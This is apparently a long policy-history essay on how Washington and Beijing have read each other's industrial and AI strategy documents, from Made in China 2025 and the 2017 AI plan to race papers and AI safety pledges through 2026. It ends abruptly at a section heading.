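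In August 2017 the Trump administration opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. The investigation's March 2018 report mentions the plan 116 times, by Chen's count. The investigators used the State Council's text as evidence of the strategy and the roadmap as evidence of the market shares Chinese firms were meant to win.

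They formally found that China forced or pressured American companies to hand over technology, and that its practices on intellectual property and innovation were unreasonable. The plan was evidence of a motive for that conduct, and it also helped to decide which goods would face tariffs. On 15 June 2018 the trade representative's office, USTR (2018), published a list of 1,102 tariff lines "generally" focused on sectors that contributed to the plan or benefited from it, such as aerospace, robotics and new materials. A 25 percent duty on 818 of them, covering about $34 billion of imports, was to start on 6 July. The other 284, covering about $16 billion, went to further review. The office left phones and televisions off the list.

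USTR also wrote of China's "stated intention of seizing economic dominance" in certain technologies. The cabinet's text set more modest goals for most of the period it covers. China was to "enter the ranks" of strong manufacturing countries by 2025, reach the middle of those ranks by 2035, and lead the world only by 2049. But the advisory committee did write of "dominating" the market for strategic chip products, so American officials had a source for the word.

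Donald Trump's administration would probably have imposed the tariffs without the plan. He had campaigned on trade with China in 2016, when hardly any American newspaper had mentioned the plan, and American companies had complained about forced technology transfer for years. The administration used the plan as a ready-made list of industries and a Chinese document to point to, much as DARPA had used Japan's computer project.

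### Beijing drops the name

Chinese officials answered that Washington had misunderstood what kind of document Made in China 2025 was. An April 2018 commentary in China Daily, a state newspaper, complained that the investigators had confused a development plan with an industrial policy, and that texts like Made in China 2025 served only as "visionary guidelines". *The facts and China's position on China-US trade friction* (China Daily, 2018), the government's September white paper, called the plan "an introductory paper describing a vision". It added that American papers on advanced manufacturing had inspired the plan, and that it was open to foreign companies.

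The white paper described the May 2015 text fairly but was wrong about the policy, because by then Beijing had created a special fund, told local governments to spend money and praised those that did. An official in Washington who believed the white paper would have underestimated what was happening in Chinese cities.

By then the name was already disappearing from public view. Chen found that mentions in the official outlets all but stopped on 17 May 2018, two weeks after a round of trade talks had failed. A later leak confirmed that the Central Propaganda Department had told the media not to mention it. In June, Reuters reported that Beijing was playing the plan down (Martina, Yao and Chen, *Facing U.S. blowback, Beijing softens 'Made in China 2025' message*, 2018). In December, Caixin Global reported that the plan had been dropped from a list of local government priorities (*'Made in China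 2025' Dropped From List of Local Government Priorities*, 2018). The following March, Premier Li Keqiang left the plan out of his annual report after featuring it three years in a row (China-US Focus, *Beijing Drops Contentious 'Made in China 2025' Slogan, but Policy Remains*, 2019).

Chen calls the silence a "concession in perception". The American negotiators had asked for an end to subsidies, and dropping a slogan did not end any. Chinese outlets kept writing about "indigenous innovation" and wrote more about "core technology". Dropping the name was a weak signal of any change in policy, since China gave up nothing by doing it. Chen also notes that the gag order came in the same week that Trump offered relief to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company under American sanctions, though that may be coincidence.

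The change made China's plans harder to follow. MERICS's *Evolving Made in China 2025* found that the phrase "self sufficiency rate" had largely disappeared from policy papers along with the name. Rhodium Group attributes growing opacity around Chinese technology to national security concerns. The advisory committee still issued new editions of its roadmap in 2017, 2019 and 2023, but the title of the 2023 edition omits the words Made in China 2025. When foreign governments punish a rival for the wording of its plans, the rival may publish less about them.

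### Which targets China met

As the plan's deadline approached, several organisations graded it. Blaugher and colleagues compared their results with those of Senator Marco Rubio's office, Bloomberg, the South China Morning Post, The Wire China, the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China and Rhodium Group.

| Evaluation | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rubio's office, 2024 | Global competitiveness | Leadership or substantial progress everywhere except agricultural machinery |
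| Bloomberg, 2024 | 13 technologies | Leads in five, competitive in seven, behind in commercial aircraft |
| South China Morning Post, 2024 | More than 260 targets | 86% met |
| EU Chamber, 2025 | Self-sufficiency in ten sectors | Leads in three, still relies heavily on foreign suppliers in seven |
| The Wire China, 2025 | Sectors, in historical context | Success in six |
| Rhodium Group, May 2025 | Imports, foreign firms, competitiveness, technology | Strong on all four in high-speed rail and power equipment, mixed elsewhere |
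| Blaugher and colleagues, November 2025 | Market share, local sourcing and technology targets | Targets broadly met in about half the sectors |

Most of the disagreement comes from how success is measured. China has installed huge numbers of industrial robots, which The Wire China counts as success, but Chinese robot makers missed their targets for the home market. The South China Morning Post's figure of 86 percent of targets met gives every target equal weight, so missing a target for a material counts the same as missing one for an airliner. Even the lowest-scoring sector, new materials, had met 75 percent of its targets.

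Blaugher and colleagues counted electric vehicles, electrical equipment, medicines and medical devices, ships, and space equipment among the successes. They also found that China was already on course to dominate ships and electrical equipment before 2015, so the plan was only partly responsible. There were also failures within the successful sectors. By mid-2024, for example, Chinese suppliers provided just 25.6 percent of the country's medical imaging equipment.

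Chips, which worried Washington most, were among the areas where China most clearly missed its targets. Chinese production met 16.6 percent of domestic demand in 2020, about a third of the forecast. Chinese firms were also supposed to hold half the domestic market for chipmaking equipment by 2020, but they held 16 percent in late 2024. Yet China's share of world production capacity for the older types of chip used in cars and appliances rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023.

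The Chinese government was serious about its chip targets, even though it missed some of them. By 2024 it had put more than $150 billion into chips, about three times what the United States set aside for chip manufacturing under its 2022 CHIPS Act. It fell short partly because foreign companies kept their best technology at home. From October 2022, American export controls also made it harder for Chinese firms to buy advanced equipment, which probably put some of the targets out of reach.

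The American reading of the plan therefore holds up better than most of the alarms since 1957. Rhodium Group's later report, *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, concludes that China carried out much of the strategy, but not all. The main errors were reading the plan too precisely, such as by treating a forecast as a quota, and missing its drawbacks. Rhodium's 2025 assessment found that productivity growth had stagnated over the decade and that overcapacity had strained relations with trading partners. Readers who saw only a smoothly run national effort would have missed these problems.

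The effect of the American response is much less clear. Chinese state support kept growing after the tariffs, but it had been growing before them, and no evaluation separates the tariffs' effect from the earlier trend. MERICS wrote in 2025 that Trump's second-term trade policy was almost certain to convince China's leader, Xi Jinping, that the country was on the right path. It also reported talk of a successor plan for 2035, possibly with a less conspicuous name.

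### The 2017 AI plan

In July 2017, about nine months after the Obama White House issued its own reports on AI, the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its best-known goal was to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan also set a target size for the AI industry at each stage.

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
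| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Keep up with the most advanced countries | more than 150 billion | more than 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | more than 400 billion | more than 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Lead the world in theory, technology and uses | more than 1 trillion | more than 10 trillion |

One trillion yuan was about $150 billion at the time. These figures are aspirational targets for companies' output, not for government spending.

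Two American researchers who read Chinese warned early against treating the plan as a central command. Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford University, argued in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) that the central government guided many ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments, each with its own interests. On his rough index of national AI capacity, China scored about half as much as the United States. In *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), Matt Sheehan, then at MacroPolo, explained that the plan's main effect was to tell local officials which projects would please their superiors. He argued that the plan could matter a great deal without being a blueprint, because thousands of officials would respond to it at once, some of them wastefully.

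Some Americans also believed that the Chinese government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown's CSET estimated the total for 2018 at a few billion dollars, roughly as much as the US government planned to spend in 2020. They had only low to moderate confidence in that figure because the budgets they worked from were incomplete, but they were more confident that the true sum was not in the tens of billions. Their estimate covered public research spending, so it does not show how much help Chinese AI companies received in other ways.

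The corrections spread less widely than the claims. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, told members of the House Armed Services Committee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In the article's account, he did not distinguish public research money from other kinds. Sam Altman of OpenAI had gone further in 2017, telling American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions of dollars to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

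### How Americans used the plan

The 2017 plan was useful to people with different aims. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes several. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that regulating technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2019 Mark Esper, the Secretary of Defense, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended increasing the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold and tightening controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

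Some of this became policy. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Officials had other reasons for those controls, including the military uses of computing, and by then they had much more recent evidence than China's 2017 plan. The plan had the most influence at the beginning, when it gave a date and an official source to the idea that China meant to overtake the United States.

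By 2025 both sides of the dispute over chip controls were citing competition with China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted tighter controls so that China could not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued that America would win by selling its technology everywhere. Lobbyists had also cited Chinese competition in 2024 to oppose a Californian AI safety bill. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, described the rule in Washington as "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

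Transformer's article argues against the race story, and its author has co-written a paper with people who think the race is largely a fiction. It is easy to check who said what, but that does not show that the speakers were insincere. Amodei and many of the officials who designed the 2022 controls seem to have believed that whoever first built very powerful AI would gain a lasting advantage, a belief that did not depend on any Chinese text.

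### AI Plus and the current five-year plan

The question of what China is trying to build became more pressing after 2022, when ChatGPT made AGI a serious subject in Washington. In 2024 the congressional commission whose staff later graded Made in China 2025 recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. China's main AI policy, by contrast, emphasizes the use of AI. In its August 2025 opinions on "AI Plus", the State Council (2025) asked local governments and ministries to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

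AI Plus has followed the usual path from cabinet to ministries. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, one of the follow-on documents, calls for officials to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises and build a world-leading open-source ecosystem, according to CSET's translation. Both AI Plus and this document are in force as official policy, but neither is a law, and how much money they receive will depend, as before, on local governments.

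The State Council's opinions do not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026 and covering 2026 to 2030, includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This is one line in a plan whose many chapters range from traditional industries to emerging ones, as laid out in Sinocism's bilingual text, *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Sheehan, now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that AI Plus is very much in line with how the Communist Party saw AI six years earlier, as a tool for its economic, political and social goals.

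The absence of AGI from a public plan is weak evidence that nobody in Beijing is pursuing it. A government with a secret programme would publish much the same AI Plus document, just as the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while running a secret weapons programme. Evidence about resources is stronger, because a large programme needs computing power, and Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise it. The funding of private laboratories is also evidence against a large programme. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese companies, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

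The evidence is still compatible with a competition over powerful AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a government can change its priorities faster than it can build data centres. But the evidence does count against Altman's 2017 claim that the Chinese state was already running a crash programme for AGI. Nothing in the plans or the known spending since then supports it.

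### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (2026) reported the proposal under the headline *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, but the controls described in the article are narrower than the headline suggests. The draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use Chinese models through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

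The ministry's assurances are weak evidence of its intentions until it starts to grant or refuse licences. The exemption for open-source work is better evidence, because Chinese companies have won many of their foreign users by giving models away, and a government determined to keep its technology to itself would have had reason to close that route first.

The list of technologies and the licensing rules were still in draft in early December 2026, but ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

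## American AI strategy papers as read in Beijing, 2016 to 2026

In October 2016, three months before it left office, the Obama administration published two reports on AI. Chinese planners, already startled by a computer program's victory at the board game Go, seem to have taken the reports as a sign that the United States had made AI a national priority. China's State Council issued its own AI plan nine months later. Since 2024 Americans have written much bolder papers, some calling for a race to AI that matches or far exceeds human ability. Most of these papers had no official standing, and outsiders know little about how Chinese leaders interpreted them.

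### The White House reports

The first report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came from the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates research policy across the federal government. It surveyed the technology and made recommendations to agencies. It also called for AI systems to be governable, open and able to work with people, according to *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a notice from the American privacy group EPIC. The second report proposed a strategic plan for federally funded research. A third, on automation and the economy, came out at the end of 2016.

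All three documents were advisory and could not commit money, and the officials who might have asked Congress for it left in January 2017. The next administration sought to cut research funding across the government by 15 percent in its 2018 budget. *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, an early 2018 news article, reported that the White House science office still had no director. Michael Kratsios, who was running it, insisted that AI had been a priority "since Day 1". The administration put federal spending on AI research at $3 billion for 2017, up from about $1 billion in 2015, but admitted that the figures were not comparable.

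### AlphaGo, the reports and the 2017 plan

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players of the time. Ding (2018) reports in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that two professors who advised on the State Council's plan called this a "Sputnik moment" that made officials rethink their AI strategy at once. In April Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what the match meant for command in war. When AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, the government banned news outlets from covering it. Quartz also cites two professors on the effect of the Go defeats, but its account and Ding's both come from the same New York Times article, so they count as one report with unnamed sources.

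The White House reports also attracted attention in China. Ding notes that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, rose sharply when they appeared, though the year's biggest spike followed AlphaGo's win. The reports had stated that China now published more journal articles mentioning deep learning than the United States did. By 24 October, China Daily was asking Chinese technologists about that passage (Liu 2016, *Tech savvies' views on China's AI 'fever'*).

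Elsa Kania, an American analyst who helped translate the 2017 plan, called the American papers "seemingly the impetus for the formulation of China's national A.I. strategy". The order of events only partly supports her claim.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three Chinese ministries issue a robotics plan |
| May 2016 | China publishes a three-year plan for its AI industry |
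| July 2016 | President Xi Jinping says China should seize the high ground in AI |
| July 2016 | The government lists 15 science "megaprojects", none of them for AI |
| August 2016 | A senior scientist calls for a national AI plan lasting a decade or longer |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes its two reports |
| February 2017 | AI becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| July 2017 | The State Council issues its AI plan |

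Chinese planning was under way before October 2016. The *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, issued that May, was one of the country's earliest national strategies for the AI industry, according to CSET's translation. In August, Tan Tieniu, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said he wanted China to have a world-leading AI industry by 2025, Xinhua reported in *Expert Calls for Long-term Blueprint for China's AI Industry* (2016).

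The megaprojects are the best evidence for Kania's view. AI was not on the list that officials announced in July 2016, four months after AlphaGo's win. They added it in February 2017, after the American reports, and the designation brought substantial funding. But the Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed the addition, and it may have been working on the proposal before the reports came out in October.

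Several people noticed that the Chinese plan closely resembled the American reports. Kania and Gregory Allen titled their 2017 Foreign Policy article *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future*. Both governments' planners wanted more long-term research funding, more trained researchers, recruits from abroad and companies willing to share data. Almost any government that consulted computer scientists in 2016 would have ended up with that list, so the resemblance is weak evidence of copying. Ding suggests, as one of several reasonable hypotheses, that American strategy partly inspired the plan, but warns in a footnote that this may be "mirror-imaging", the assumption that others interpret events as one would oneself.

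China's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) states that the major developed countries were treating AI as a matter of national security and issuing more and more strategies for it, and that China had to take the initiative. The opening section, where these statements appear, names no American report (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

In a 2017 book, researchers from the technology company Tencent and an institute under China's industry ministry wrote that the United States had more AI strategies and policy reports than any other country. They added that "its every move necessarily affects the fate of all of humanity", and that China had followed the United States and Canada in releasing a national AI strategy. Yet a few months later Jack Clark, who ran policy at OpenAI, complained that the United States had no central national strategy. The researchers had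 mistaken the advice of an administration that had left office for settled policy. They were right that the United States led the field, but its lead came mostly from companies that did not need a White House plan.

Tan, the scientist who had asked for a plan in August 2016, told China's top legislators in a lecture that the American research plan of October 2016 emphasised general AI, meaning systems that are not limited to one kind of task. The lecture, a rare record of what officials heard, appears in Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. General AI was one research topic among many in the American plan, and the survey published with it put such systems at least decades away. But Tan did not raise an alarm about the American plan. He said that general AI was still in its starting phase and that earlier slumps in the field had come from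 unrealistic goals. He also complained that after AlphaGo's victory local governments and investors had "swarmed like bees" into the industry.

The sponsors of the 2017 plan had their own reasons for wanting it. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) wrote in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* that the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, was clearly behind the plan and linked AI to virtually every other programme it ran. They also said the plan was aimed mainly at domestic problems, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country. Like the American officials who had pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, these planners could use a foreign paper to support something they already wanted. The reports and AlphaGo probably hastened the plan and raised its rank, but China would have had an AI plan without them.

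### The papers that call for a race

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would give a decisive military advantage to whoever had it first. He wanted the United States to stay ahead and, once its victory was clear, offer China a deal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes passages in which China would accept limits on the technology in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference. Aschenbrenner expected a formidable opponent "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] mobilizes in the race to AGI", which he treated as a possibility that had not yet happened.

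That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose staff later graded Made in China 2025, advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to AGI. The phrase, which appears in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), refers to the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The commission can advise Congress, but it cannot fund such a programme or order an agency to start one.

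*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the national commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. It is often grouped with Aschenbrenner's essays because it also expected superintelligence to bring enormous power. It compared a nation that alone possessed the technology to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But it warned against a race, saying it might push officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology. It proposed deterrence instead, in which each power would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. This was hardly reassuring to a Chinese reader, because it showed that prominent Americans were discussing attacks on data centres.

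The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, criticised the administration for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". The administration also wanted the world to buy American chips, models and software, so the race was partly for customers. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission and directing the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' computers and data so that AI could speed up scientific research. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, though the mission was not a programme to build AGI.

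Anthropic, which builds frontier models, published *2028* in May 2026. The paper urged the US government to tighten export controls on chips and to stop Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic thought these steps could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper warned that the word "race" could suggest a finish line after which one side had won for good, though it sometimes used the word itself. It also supported safety talks with Chinese experts.

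| Paper | Author | Legal status | Money attached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Private essays | None |
| Annual report, November 2024 | Congressional advisory commission | Advice to Congress | None, but asked Congress to fund a programme |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Private paper | None |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | White House | Official plan for federal agencies | No budget of its own |
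| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | President Trump | Executive order, binding on agencies | Whatever Congress gives the Department of Energy |
| *2028*, May 2026 | Anthropic | Company policy paper | None |

The papers that discussed superintelligence most openly had the least authority. The two official texts used the language of races and the Manhattan Project, but to describe exports and scientific research. Anyone in Beijing who read them all as one plan would wrongly conclude that a secret crash programme had been recommended in 2024 and ordered a year later.

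Legal status is a poorer guide here than it was for missiles, though. Anthropic is a private company, but it is one of the few organisations that might build what these papers describe, and it is spending its own money to try. Chinese military researchers who treated DeepMind as an extension of American state power were wrong about who controlled it, but they had good reason to study what the laboratory could do.

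### What Beijing made of them

No documents comparable to the Kataev papers, which revealed how the Soviet arms industry had discussed SDI, have come out of Beijing. Outsiders therefore do not know whether China's leaders believed the commission's recommendation was American policy, or whether Aschenbrenner's essays ever reached them. To learn how Beijing read the papers published since 2024, outsiders depend on public commentary, much of it relayed by Americans arguing for a position.

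Anthropic's paper quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who said that his country was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had suddenly mounted a machine gun. The analyst was responding to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, not to a strategy paper. The paper also cites executives at Chinese laboratories who worried about falling behind for lack of chips. Officials and state media have suggested that chip controls are futile, which Anthropic thinks is an attempt to influence American policymakers. Anthropic may well be right about that, but its paper accepted the Chinese statements that supported its argument and discounted those that did not.

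At a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. His officials had presumably prepared the proposal before they saw the American text, since the conference takes place every year, though the timing makes it look like a reply. The proposal does at least show how Beijing wanted to appear at that moment. The AI Plus opinions that followed in August did not mention AGI, so if the American papers had frightened Chinese leaders into a race, those leaders were not announcing it.

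### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The journalist Garrison Lovely responded to the commission's report the month it appeared with an article titled *China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race*, which argued that the evidence for a Chinese race to AGI was thin. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying came from technology companies.

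Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They add that China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They also doubt that Washington is consistently racing, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Their doubt is reasonable, because a government that believed the next few years would decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips it most needed.

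Two of these three authors had already written *Against Racing to AGI*, so they were not neutral on the question. Some of their evidence is also quickly going out of date. China proposed its own export controls on AI technologies the same month their paper appeared, and Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves. Both steps are what one would expect to see early in a race, though neither proves that there is one.

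Those who worry about China reply that its behaviour justifies concern whatever its documents contain. Anthropic notes that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that China's armed forces expect AI to help them catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. Ding described national and local programmes to bring AI researchers to China, and state funds that had invested more than $1 billion in start-ups by 2018. CNAS (2019) criticised much American commentary on China but still concluded that Xi and other leaders saw leadership in AI as critical to military and economic power.

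This reply is convincing about AI in general. A country can threaten its rivals with better drones, hacking tools and surveillance without ever aiming at superintelligence, and Anthropic argues in its paper that China could gain an advantage simply by deploying slightly weaker models faster. The reply is much less convincing as evidence of a race to superintelligence, because a government would fund chip factories and talent schemes under almost any AI policy. Computing power is better evidence, and it suggests China is currently badly placed to win such a race. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

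China is far behind in chips, which also makes Beijing's silence about any plan to race the United States in AI harder to interpret. Beijing might have no such plan, or it might have one and see no advantage in announcing it while the United States could still tighten export controls on chips.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, published a month after the commission's recommendation, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that American calls for a race might have given China a reason to start racing even if it was not doing so in 2024. They accept race advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, but argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that saw the project coming would have reason to attack it before it was finished. A technology able to defeat a superpower's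 army could also destroy its owner if control failed, and the few people who did control it could overpower their own country's democracy.

If governments see these dangers, each prefers that nobody race and will race only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Suppose a government values the four possible outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

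| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so holding back is better only when p is above two-thirds. If winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did. Many advocates of a race have this second case, a prisoner's dilemma, in mind, and in it a reassuring paper could not change either state's choice.

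In a trust dilemma, a weak signal can change a government's decision. Suppose Beijing is 70 percent confident that Washington will hold back, and then reads an official panel's call for a Manhattan Project. Suppose also that such a report would appear with a probability of 90 percent if Washington were planning a race and 60 percent if it were not. By Bayes' rule, Beijing's confidence falls to 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.27), or about 61 percent. If racing becomes the safer choice somewhere between those two levels of confidence, the nine-point drop is enough to change Beijing's decision. A government that started at 90 percent would fall to about 86 percent and still hold back.

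Katzke and Futerman point to language that could have such an effect. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that democracies might turn their lead in AI into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The phrase would probably alarm the Chinese Communist Party, whose leaders have studied that collapse for decades to avoid a similar one.

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on Chinese leaders believing in superintelligence, which outsiders cannot confirm. If they regard it as science fiction, American papers about it will not alarm them much, though enough such papers might change their minds. When Katzke and Futerman wrote, they judged that the case for a race to superintelligence was gaining influence in Washington but had not yet significantly affected American military or industrial policy, which still aimed at a general technological lead.

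They propose an agreement with inspections, which they think is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That claim is the most doubtful step in their argument, because companies need the same advanced chips to train their strongest models and to serve their customers. Inspectors who found a large data centre would still have to work out what it was computing.

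## How AI safety pledges have been read by rivals, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 governments and companies have repeatedly promised to limit, test or slow the development of AI. Most of these promises could be broken with little consequence, so rivals have learned little from them. The sharpest dispute came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a worldwide slowdown and for measures to hold China back. Chinese state media treated the slowdown as cover for holding China back. He did want to keep China behind, but that does not show that he was feigning his fear of the technology. Less than two weeks later Washington and Beijing agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of incidents, but neither gained any way of checking what the other did.

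### The promises and their price

In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China asked all countries to keep AI under human control and to test it according to its risks. The text also opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". This was plainly a complaint about the chip controls the United States had imposed the year before, so an American would have been right to read the initiative as partly an argument against export controls.

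Two weeks later, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together on understanding the danger. No signatory promised to limit anything, so it is hard to say what would count as a breach. Refusing to sign such a text also has little consequence. At the Paris summit of February 2025, China signed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain declined and faced no penalty.

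Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, made more precise promises in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. But each company set its own threshold and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it.

Anthropic's later experience gives some idea of the consequences of retreating from such a promise. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That November, signatories including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker called it "not a safe AI company" in a statement whose organisers cited the February decision (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). Investors, at least, did not punish the company, which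 went public the next day in the largest share offering on record.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No outsider could detect a breach, but the statement is believable because it matches both sides' interests, and neither leader appeared to want a machine to make that decision. Meselson's case for giving up biological weapons similarly rested on American self-interest.

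A month later seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance with close links to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and be more open about the models. Breaking these commitments might hurt a Chinese company more than breaking the Seoul commitments would hurt an American one, since Chinese officials have many ways to make trouble for a company. But foreigners cannot see whether officials care about the commitments, so they can infer little from the signatures.

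The newest American pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

The table sorts these promises, and two others discussed below, by the four types of costly signal. Several promises fit none of the types.

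| Promise | Who made it | Cost of breaking it | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | China | Some embarrassment | Cheap talk |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Almost nothing | Cheap talk |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies | Criticism, perhaps lost customers | Weakly tied hands |
| Statement on nuclear decisions, 2024 | Biden and Xi | Nothing, unless someone finds out | Cheap talk, backed by self-interest |
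| Chinese companies' commitments, 2024 | 17 companies | Possible official displeasure | Tied hands, but invisible abroad |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | China | Money and prestige already spent | Sunk |
| White House accord, 2026 | American companies | A quarrel with the government | Tied hands; installment for the audits |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Anthropic | Nothing further, since the weeks are already lost | Sunk |

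Setting up China's new international organisation takes money and diplomatic effort, but this reveals little about Beijing's commitment to safety, because hosting such a body would bring it influence either way. The White House accord is weak because it depends on enforcement by an administration that wants to win a race. The American government can hurt a company that offends it, but this administration is unlikely to enforce a promise to slow down.

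Legislatures can make safety measures legally binding. Illinois will require independent audits of the most advanced AI models from January 2028, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for American Progress.

### Two requests in one essay

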